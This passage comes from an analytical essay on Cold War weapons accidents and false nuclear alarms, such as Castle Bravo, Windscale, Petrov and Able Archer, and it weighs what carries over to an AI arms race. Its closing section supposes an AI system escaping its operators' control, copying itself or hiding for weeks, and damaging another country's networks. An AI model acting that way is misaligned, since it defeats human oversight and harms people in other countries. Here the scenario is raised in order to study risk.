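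The rival view is high-reliability theory. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers pointed out that some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found expert staff, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems. Front-line workers could break a rule that made no sense in an emergency. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) also lists continuous training, learning from near misses and imagining how things could fail, but leaves open whether such organisations are "more chimera than reality".

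Leveson and colleagues think both sides misclassified their examples. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Air traffic control, a favourite example of the optimists, is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between planes. The optimists also observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could easily delay or divert an aircraft. On this view, accidents depend more on design choices than on the type of technology. But loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so a competitor in a hurry has a reason to remove the slack that makes them safe.

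In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces. They were a hard case for Perrow's theory because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and its safety record looked excellent. Sagan examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, early-warning systems, and the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule in Greenland. If high-reliability theory were right, he should have found few serious failures and quick corrections.

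Past nuclear weapons programmes had many near misses that outsiders learned about only later, and haste caused some of them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Air Force crews in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service without the normal safety checks. They kept the launch equipment and codes together, so one person could physically have launched an armed missile.

*Limits of safety*, a conference abstract of Sagan's argument, gives three reasons why there is a limit to how safe such organisations can be. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness, so they fail together. The parts of the system are tightly coupled, so a failure spreads quickly. People inside the organisation protect their own interests, which limits how much they learn from accidents.

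Leveson and colleagues note that the near misses could show either that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked, so they don't settle the dispute on their own. How the organisations responded is a better test, because a reliable organisation should report a failure and remove its cause. Sagan's evidence that they learned poorly is therefore more damaging to high-reliability theory than the number of near misses.

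### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons (equal to 15 million tons of TNT), although the designers had expected about 6. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away.

Competition with the Soviet Union put strong pressure on the American hydrogen bomb programme. The first American hydrogen device, tested as "Mike" in 1952, weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device that a bomber could carry. According to *Castle Bravo*, a US government history (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), Washington responded with an Emergency Capability Program to produce a usable bomb as soon as possible, and redirected the Castle tests to support it.

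The planners had also misjudged the fallout from the earlier Mike test. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that Mike produced a lot of fallout, but the wind blew it over open sea and the monitors were on islands. The planners thought there had been very little, and concluded that they had been too cautious in evacuating the nearest inhabited atoll before the test. Military budgets were shrinking too, and the policy for Castle was to make every effort to avoid evacuating anyone.

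Planners put the Bravo test on a coral reef because the scientists needed solid ground for their measuring equipment. An explosion on a reef throws up heavy radioactive grains that soon fall back to earth. Officials later blamed an unexpected change in the wind, but Kunkle and Ristvet found that the forecast wind direction was about 10 degrees off at the important heights, which was within the normal error.

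Bravo's yield was not a complete surprise. Wellerstein gives 6 megatons as the highest prediction, but Kunkle and Ristvet cite a message of 18 February in which the designers allowed for 15. They also argue that some fallout would have reached the islands even at the expected yield. By their figures, a person who stayed on Rongelap Atoll throughout would have received about 180 roentgens of radiation from Bravo, a test on the reef, but only 11 from Romeo, an 11-megaton test on a barge four weeks later. The winds also differed, but the comparison suggests that the reef did more harm than the extra yield.

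Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) adds the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that radiation may have made worse. Wellerstein mentions a suggestion that aggressive medical treatment contributed to his death. The later toll is also uncertain. According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from all the American tests might account for up to 1.6% of cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970. For the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, the estimate was 55% of cancers.

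Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, misled the public about the accident. He blamed the wind and claimed that the fishing boat had been inside the official danger area, when it was 14 miles outside. Strauss also wrote that the Americans had evacuated the islanders immediately, but they took two days. The military had drawn the danger area to keep spies away, so it had little to do with fallout. American officials refused to tell the fishermen's doctors what the radioactive ash contained. But Wellerstein finds no real evidence that the United States exposed the islanders on purpose.

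### The Windscale fire, 1957

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. By 1957 it was also trying to develop a hydrogen bomb, partly under pressure from the Soviet Union. Ministers hoped the bomb would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again, and they wanted to succeed before an international agreement could ban testing.

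The new weapons needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. To make it, engineers loaded the reactors with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. They also trimmed the cooling fins on the uranium fuel cartridges, because the fins absorbed neutrons they needed.

The reactors' graphite cores slowly stored energy, which operators had to release from time to time by heating the core. During one such release, in October 1957, the operators thought from the instrument readings that it was dying out, so they heated the core again. But the instruments were not in the hottest places, and a cartridge probably burst and caught fire. On 10 October the operators noticed the temperature rising and blew in more air to cool the core, but the air fed the flames. Carbon dioxide failed to put the fire out. The next day they used water, knowing it might cause an explosion, and the fire died down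 once they also shut off the air.

Nobody died in the fire. Estimates based on radiation doses suggest that it would eventually cause about 100 fatal cancers, though studies of people's health point to a lower number. Filters on the chimneys prevented a worse release. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction, and critics of the extra expense had called them "Cockcroft's Folly".

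The government banned local milk and published a short account that blamed the staff for errors of judgement. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, fearing it would endanger nuclear cooperation with Washington, and it stayed secret until 1988. Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb four weeks after the fire, and the United States resumed cooperation the following year. The concealment therefore seems to have done the government little harm at the time, which is a bad incentive for anyone deciding whether to report an accident.

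### The Nedelin explosion, 1960

In 1960 the Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach the United States, although Khrushchev claimed it was turning out missiles like sausages. The ones it had took many hours to prepare. Crews could launch the new R-16 faster because its fuel could stay in the tanks for longer. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, wanted a test flight before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November.

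On 23 October, the first R-16 was fuelled and on its pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan when an electrical fault burst some of the seals that kept fuel away from the engines. The safe course was to drain the missile and send it back for repair. This would have taken weeks and missed the deadline, so the managers had engineers repair it on the pad with its tanks full.

The next evening, about half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a device that controlled the order of events in flight. The missile's batteries were already connected, and the device sent a signal that started the second-stage engine. The exhaust burned through the fuelled first stage below. Many people with no work to do there were standing around the missile, partly because Nedelin was sitting near it and others did not want to look less brave.

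In 1994, a Russian state commission put the death toll at 78, including Nedelin, while other counts exceed 120. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials told bereaved families to keep quiet. The Soviet press did not describe the explosion until 1989.

Secrecy also kept lessons from reaching the other side. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, where ordinary materials burn fiercely. The Soviet Union hid his death until the 1980s. In January 1967 three American astronauts died in a fire in an Apollo capsule filled with pure oxygen. News of a cosmonaut's death would have been hard to ignore, though it might not have saved the astronauts, because American laboratories had already had oxygen fires.

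### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979

The accident at Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, came out of a biological arms race that the United States had already left. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network that employed at least 30,000 people. Many of its scientists believed that the Americans were breaking the treaty too.

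On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The best-known explanation comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, who later moved to the United States. By his account, workers removed a clogged filter from a drying machine's exhaust and left a note, but nobody recorded the removal in the logbook. The next shift ran the machine without a filter for hours before someone noticed. Alibek was not there and heard the story from colleagues, so the details are less certain than the release itself.

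At least 68 people died, and some estimates are closer to 100. The exact number is uncertain because the KGB, the Soviet security service, took the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. But two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which showed that victims had breathed in the spores. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on 2 April. By the time those findings appeared in 1994, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

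The secrecy may have caused deaths as well as concealing them. Anthrax is treatable if doctors recognise it early, but for the first days the city's doctors did not know what they were treating. The plant's commanders could not have warned them without revealing that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The American Patriot air defence system was nearly twenty years old when it shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, during the invasion of Iraq. The shootdowns killed three airmen.

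Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each launch, or an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the computer had to act in seconds and almost anything approaching was hostile. Patriot worked in crowded skies, where its software was more likely to confuse a plane with a missile. Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army for over 35 years, says the early guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

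That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi missiles too fast for manual control. Despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. Hawley urged caution in 1992 and "got nowhere". According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing found that crews had trained mainly against missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

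The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three other weaknesses. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as many exercises had shown. Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and headquarters. The Army had also taught crews to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but the war involved 9 missile engagements and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment.

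After the Tornado was lost, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could check a target again before firing. Days later, interference between radars produced a false missile track. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, one fired at once and destroyed the F-18. This fits Perrow's theory closely, since a safeguard added after one accident interacted with the rest of the system to produce another. But high-reliability theorists could reply that a well-trained crew would have known what the order would do.

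Whether Patriot performed badly depends on the measure. It shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 flights, and the Defense Science Board judged its missile defence a substantial success. But two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Even a very reliable automatic weapon can make fatal mistakes if it observes friendly aircraft millions of times.

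### Would these accidents have happened without a rival?

Without the Cold War, probably nobody would have tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini or dried anthrax in Sverdlovsk. In that sense, the arms race caused all four programme accidents. But a governance floor does not end an arms race, so a more useful question is whether the same programme would have had the same accident if it had not been in a hurry.

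The Nedelin explosion probably would not have happened without a deadline, which was the main reason to repair a fuelled missile on its pad. But launch pads are dangerous even without a rush. In March 1980 a Vostok rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk in northern Russia and killed 48 people, although that type had been flying for 16 years and had failed in flight only once.

Haste also made the Windscale fire more likely, because the changes for tritium production added flammable material and reduced the margin for error. Some risk would have remained without those changes, since the graphite stored energy regardless of what the reactor was producing.

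It is less clear that haste caused the Bravo accident. The rush for a deliverable bomb left little time to re-examine Mike's fallout, but a slower programme might still have believed the same mistaken measurements. The schedule even delayed the test, because the commander had orders not to fire before 1 March. Everything was ready by 27 February, and the winds were somewhat better on that day and the next.

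There is little evidence of haste at Sverdlovsk, and a missing filter is an ordinary maintenance error. Rivalry explains the plant's existence and the secrecy around it better than it explains the leak. Incoming missiles put the Patriot crews under time pressure, but no rival had forced the Army to neglect their training for 12 years.

The 1986 Chernobyl explosion is a useful comparison because it happened at a civilian power station, during a test whose schedule was not set by an arms race. Operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps after a power cut. A grid controller who needed the electricity delayed the test by about ten hours, so a less prepared night shift carried it out. They let the reactor's power fall too low, turned off safety systems and then pressed the emergency shutdown button. Because of a flaw in the control rods, the shutdown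 briefly increased the reaction.

Soviet specialists had seen the control-rod problem at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. About 30 people died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to many times that. Schedule pressure, concealed faults and ignored warnings can evidently cause a disaster even without a military rival. Chernobyl is an imperfect test of this, however, because its reactor type and much of the secrecy around it came from the nuclear weapons programme.

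These cases cannot show how much an arms race raises the accident rate. They are well known because they went wrong, and a fair test would compare hurried and unhurried programmes, including those that had no disaster. The cases are better evidence about which precautions people neglected and what those precautions would have cost:

| Accident | Neglected precaution | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Evacuating the nearest atolls, as before Mike | Ships and a few days |
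| Windscale | Measuring temperatures in the hottest parts of the core | Some new instruments and a pause to fit them |
| Nedelin | Keeping people without a task away from the pad | Almost nothing |
| Nedelin | Draining the missile before repairs | Weeks, and a missed deadline |
| Sverdlovsk | Checking the filter before each start | Minutes |
| Patriot | Requiring a person to authorise each launch | Too slow against ballistic missiles |

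Such a list is easier to write in hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which precaution would matter. But several of these precautions would hardly have slowed the programme, so a competitor could have adopted them alone without falling behind. Draining the R-16 is closer to the hockey helmet problem, because Nedelin would have had to accept a real delay while the Americans kept building missiles.

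## False alarms and misjudgements that could have started a nuclear war

A false alarm looks like an enemy attack, unlike the accidents at Bikini, Windscale, Baikonur and Sverdlovsk, and officers may have only a few minutes to find out that nothing is coming. The best-known near misses of this kind happened between 1962 and 1995, and another occurred in 2022, when India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. Historians mostly agree that these errors happened, but they disagree much more about how many other things would have had to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

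### Submarine B-59, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The American warships hunting them did not know about the torpedoes, and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. On the night of 27 October, one of the submarines, B-59, ran out of battery power and had to surface among the American ships.

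Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board and described the night in a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive has published in English. Planes passed 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired more than 300 cannon rounds. The lights and noise left the captain, Valentin Savitsky, unable to understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that if Savitsky had dived on instinct, nobody would have asked whether the plane was firing at the submarine or past it.

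The details about a nuclear order, and Arkhipov's part in stopping it, come from other submariners. Arkhipov himself mentioned neither. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, Savitsky thought the war had started, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

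This evidence has gaps. None of the men who described the order had witnessed the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. The commanders left the incident out of their December 1962 report and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. But Arkhipov wanted to defend the navy's reputation, so his admission that the captain was confused is fairly strong evidence. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, but nobody can know whether he would have fired it.

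If he had, President Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack on American ships. But there were very few obstacles to the first nuclear explosion, and nobody outside the submarine could have prevented it.

### False attacks on American screens, 1979 and 1980

The American warning system had many more checks. Satellites detected the heat of a missile launch, and radars then tracked the missile itself. Because the two methods depended on different physical effects, a fault in one was unlikely to appear in the other. Officers at four command posts compared the results and could call three levels of conference. The senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted how often they did so:

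| Conference | Participants | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | The President as well | 0 |

One of the four threat assessment conferences took place on 9 November 1979. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow entered the live system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, and screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a secret memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute of the warning, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. They declared the warning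 false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the President aboard. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Although Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, his account is probably the better evidence because he gave it to the President in secret soon afterwards.

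The alarms of 1980 came from a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, in the same format it would use for a real attack but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the first false display, on 28 May, lasted only six seconds.

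On 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, commanders sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. A command plane took off in the Pacific. It took 32 minutes to end the conference, although the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the start. The sensors showed no missiles, screens at different command posts showed different numbers, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern.

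A well-known story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, suggests that the danger was greater. Gates wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that 250 missiles had been launched, and then raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

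The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the displays showed 200 missiles and later 2,020. If the story is accurate, the President's adviser believed an attack was under way when the duty officers already doubted it. But Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and a call to Carter would not by itself have launched any weapons.

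### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked such reports. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, because Soviet commanders took it for an American spy plane.

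Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the satellite watched the American missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The designers had not foreseen this and had rushed the system into service.

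Chatham House, a London think tank, cites an estimate of 8 to 15 minutes for checking such a warning. Petrov had no confirmation from radar, and he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but reported a false alarm. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill. He had spent several weeks fixing faults in the main computer, so another officer might have trusted the computer more.

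It is doubtful that Petrov alone prevented a war. The arms control expert Pavel Podvig, writing on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), points out that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Even if all of them had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to receive a launch order. Soviet plans required leaders to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

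Podvig argues persuasively about how the system was supposed to work, but frightened leaders might not have followed the plan. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. A preliminary command could also have created a new danger if American intelligence had noticed the preparations.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The danger was that Soviet leaders would think the exercise was cover for a real attack, even though no warning system had failed. Since 1981 the KGB had been collecting signs of Western war preparations in a project called RYaN, and the 1983 exercise added new message formats and long radio silences.

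According to Chatham House, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of air units in Eastern Europe, sent missile submarines under the Arctic ice and moved nuclear missiles to their launch sites. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed some of this activity but advised against raising the American alert level. He acted on instinct, whereas standard procedure would have required him to tell his superiors. Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known the full extent of the Soviet alert.

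Historians disagree sharply about how dangerous this was. In 1990 a board of presidential intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue the opposite. It finds that RYaN was nowhere near operational in 1983 and that Soviet allies watched the exercise calmly. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told the head of East German security that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

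Yet in the same year Andropov told the KGB that its main objective was to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published that speech, along with documents in which senior Soviet officials feared a Western attack "to varying degrees". The two sets of evidence are compatible because officials could fear a first strike in general without believing that this exercise was one, and prepare for war without planning to start it.

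The Soviet air alert may have begun five days before Able Archer, in which case the exercise cannot fully explain it. Perroots wrote that the alert began on a Wednesday evening, which was 2 November, according to a passage quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Able Archer ran from 7 to 11 November. A letter reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses an Air Force report to correct a historian who wrote that the exercise began on 2 November.

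There is therefore good evidence of the Soviet alert and the general fear of attack, but little that Soviet leaders considered striking first. Miles has the better case on that last question. The incident was still dangerous, because an American counter-alert could have confirmed Soviet fears, and Perroots did not know how much depended on his advice.

### A research rocket and a stray missile

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but Chatham House found it unclear whether the notice reached the right officials. The rocket flew out to sea, and the alarm ended.

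President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the military command, for the first time. Chatham House cautions that he may have become involved only after the rocket had landed, although the popular story is that he had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Relations with the United States were fairly good. To retaliate, Russian leaders would have had to believe that an attack had begun with a single missile.

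On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan had less than four minutes to react between the missile crossing the border and the crash. India did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later, when it blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

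Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. One missile could not destroy its nuclear forces, so it lost nothing by waiting to find out what had happened. Nuclear war would have required a Pakistani strike, Indian retaliation and then a decision by one side to use nuclear weapons. That is a long sequence of events, but it would have been shorter if the missile had hit a city or a military base during a crisis.

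### How far each event was from nuclear use

| Event | Time available | What still had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| B-59 | A few minutes | The order reaches the torpedo crew and they fire |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Minutes | Commanders overlook the silent sensors, and the President orders a launch |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | About 8 to 15 minutes | Three higher command centres accept the alarm, and leaders launch without waiting for explosions |
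| Able Archer | Days | Soviet leaders decide that an attack is coming and strike first |
| Norwegian rocket | Minutes | Russian leaders treat one rocket as an attack and order a launch |
| Indian missile | Under 4 minutes to impact, but no deadline for a reply | Pakistan retaliates, the fighting grows and one side uses nuclear weapons |

The number of checks left between a false alarm and a launch is a poor measure of danger unless the checks fail independently. Suppose a serious false alarm happens once a year and must get past three checks, each of which fails one time in ten. If the checks fail independently, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1% a year. If two of them always fail together, for example because everyone is expecting an attack, the chance is 1%. People studying the procedures on paper could easily mistake one situation for the other.

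### What 45 years without nuclear war can prove

The difference between 0.1% and 1% matters a great deal over a long arms race. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is *p* and does not change, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 45 years, roughly the length of the Cold War, this gives:

| Yearly chance | Chance of war within 45 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 36% |
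| 6.4% | 95% |

The bottom row shows that the absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was low. At the usual 95% level of confidence, 45 years without nuclear war rule out only yearly chances above about 6%. Extending the period to the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 lowers the limit to about 4%. Someone who initially thought yearly chances of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should, after 45 peaceful years, favour 0.1% by only about 60 to 40.

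The counts of false alarms do not help much either. None of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 led to a missile attack conference, but four cases rule out only a chance of escalation above about 53% per conference. Even a precise figure would leave out the most important step, which is what a president would do after joining the call.

The historical record is harder to interpret because only survivors can study it. If 100 worlds each faced a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war for 45 years, about 64 would avoid one. At a 6% yearly risk, only about 6 would. Historians in every world that avoided war would look back on the same 45 years without one, and if nuclear war always killed all the historians, none would ever see a different record. This objection to relying on the record is stronger for human extinction than for nuclear war, which would probably have left some people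 alive to record it. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against very high risks, though weak evidence.

Secrecy also distorts the list of near misses. The public did not learn about Petrov until the 1990s, or about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012, and the known list is probably missing other incidents that nobody has disclosed. The stories that do become public tend to grow more dramatic with retelling, as happened with Petrov and probably with Yeltsin, so some incidents probably look more dangerous than they were.

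### Luck or working safeguards

The Americans who reviewed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 thought the safeguards had worked. In the November 1979 memorandum, Brown assured Carter that the warning system had corrected its errors before they could spread. Hart and Goldwater wrote of the June 1980 alarms that "the total system worked properly", since people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irreversible action. They thought the United States had in no sense been close to nuclear war.

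The American computer alarms support this reading quite well. Each time, officers in several places compared the displays with sensors that the fault could not affect and reached the right answer, so the outcome did not depend on one unusually wise person.

However, the alarms happened in peacetime. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan thinks officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The nuclear security expert Bruce Blair adds that American war plans from the late 1970s included the option of launching missiles while an attack was still under way. This option weakened the requirement to confirm that an attack was real.

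An incident on 3 October 1979 shows why luck and safeguards are hard to separate. A West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military aide, described the call about the warning in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) and recalled wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The rules required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the Defense Secretary, but he held back because a second radar had not confirmed the missile and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The first radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The officer relied partly on a planned safeguard, the second radar, when he made the unplanned decision to depart from the rules.

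Repairs after false alarms have a mixed record. After the November 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that new restrictions on test computers had eliminated any chance of a repeat. But months later NORAD's commander still could not reproduce the failure or say whether a person or a computer had caused it, according to a letter published by the National Security Archive. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, engineers installed a correction that failed to catch the same error three days later.

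Other fixes worked better. NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check the sensors directly before alerting crews. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the missile fields from another angle. These changes are evidence that military organisations can learn.

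But people who become more sceptical of alarms may ignore a real one, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms would have this effect. A government that fears this may speed up its response or remove a check, which would make the next false alarm more dangerous.

The American alarms are good evidence that independent sensors work in peacetime. The B-59 incident is better evidence of luck, since the outcome may have depended on a blocked stairway and on Arkhipov being there. Able Archer is in between, because Perroots made a sensible judgement without the information he needed.

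### What carries over to AI

Decision times will probably be short in an AI arms race too. In a 1980 document published by the National Security Archive, Brown defended partly automatic warning by arguing that missiles arrive too quickly for people to gather and combine the data. Governments have the same reason to automate defences against cyberattacks and drones. If those defences also responded by themselves, people would not have the few minutes that officers at NORAD had to notice that something was wrong.

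Ambiguous signals are also a problem for AI systems. Chatham House concludes from Petrov's case that programmers cannot anticipate every situation, and that a system trained in one environment may fail in another. AI may even make cross-checking harder. Sunlight reflected off clouds can cause a false alarm on a satellite but not on a radar, whereas two AI monitors trained on similar data could make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real attack.

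AI accidents would differ from nuclear false alarms in some ways. Officers at NORAD only had to judge whether missiles were on their way, and half an hour later they would have known for certain. If an AI system escaped its operators' control, there may be no fixed time by which they would know. The system could copy itself or remain hidden for weeks, so waiting might make the problem worse. On the other hand, most AI accidents would not threaten to destroy a country's nuclear forces within minutes, so its leaders would have less reason to retaliate quickly.

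The Indian missile incident resembles loss of control of an AI system more closely than the false alarms do. The missile did enter Pakistan, and the uncertainty was about whether anyone had meant to send it. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country and damaged networks in another, the second country would also have to work out whether anyone had intended it, and better sensors would not help. It would depend on the first country for an explanation, perhaps before that country's own officials had heard from the company that built the system.

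## Measures that made the nuclear arms race safer while it continued

The nuclear arms race is the best historical test of whether rivals can reduce accident risk while they keep racing. Between 1961 and 1988, the combined American and Soviet stockpiles grew from about 25,000 warheads to more than 60,000. Over the same period, the United States redesigned its weapons to make them less likely to detonate in a crash or fire, and it stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. The two countries also signed agreements on accidents, missile tests and naval conduct.

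The table gives rounded stockpiles in the year of each main accident or agreement. The Pentagon has declassified the American figures, while the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Year | Accident or measure | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Goldsboro crash | 22,000 | 2,500 |
| 1963 | Hotline | 28,000 | 4,200 |
| 1966 | Palomares crash | 31,000 | 7,000 |
| 1968 | Thule crash, end of airborne alert, new safety limits | 30,000 | 9,400 |
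| 1971 | Agreement on nuclear accidents | 26,000 | 13,000 |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | 27,000 | 14,500 |
| 1988 | Agreement on launch notifications | 23,000 | about 40,000 |

Serious accidents with American nuclear weapons became much rarer after 1968. The Pentagon's list has 32: 19 in the 1950s, 12 from 1960 to 1968, none in the 1970s and one in 1980. The stockpile shrank by only about a quarter from its 1967 peak to 1988, too little to explain the drop.

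The list is incomplete. For example, it omits a fire in September 1980, when a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons burned for about three hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind kept the flames away from the weapons. There is no comparable Soviet record, so the evidence of improvement covers only the American side. At least three Soviet submarines sank with nuclear weapons on board between 1970 and 1989.

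### The end of airborne alert

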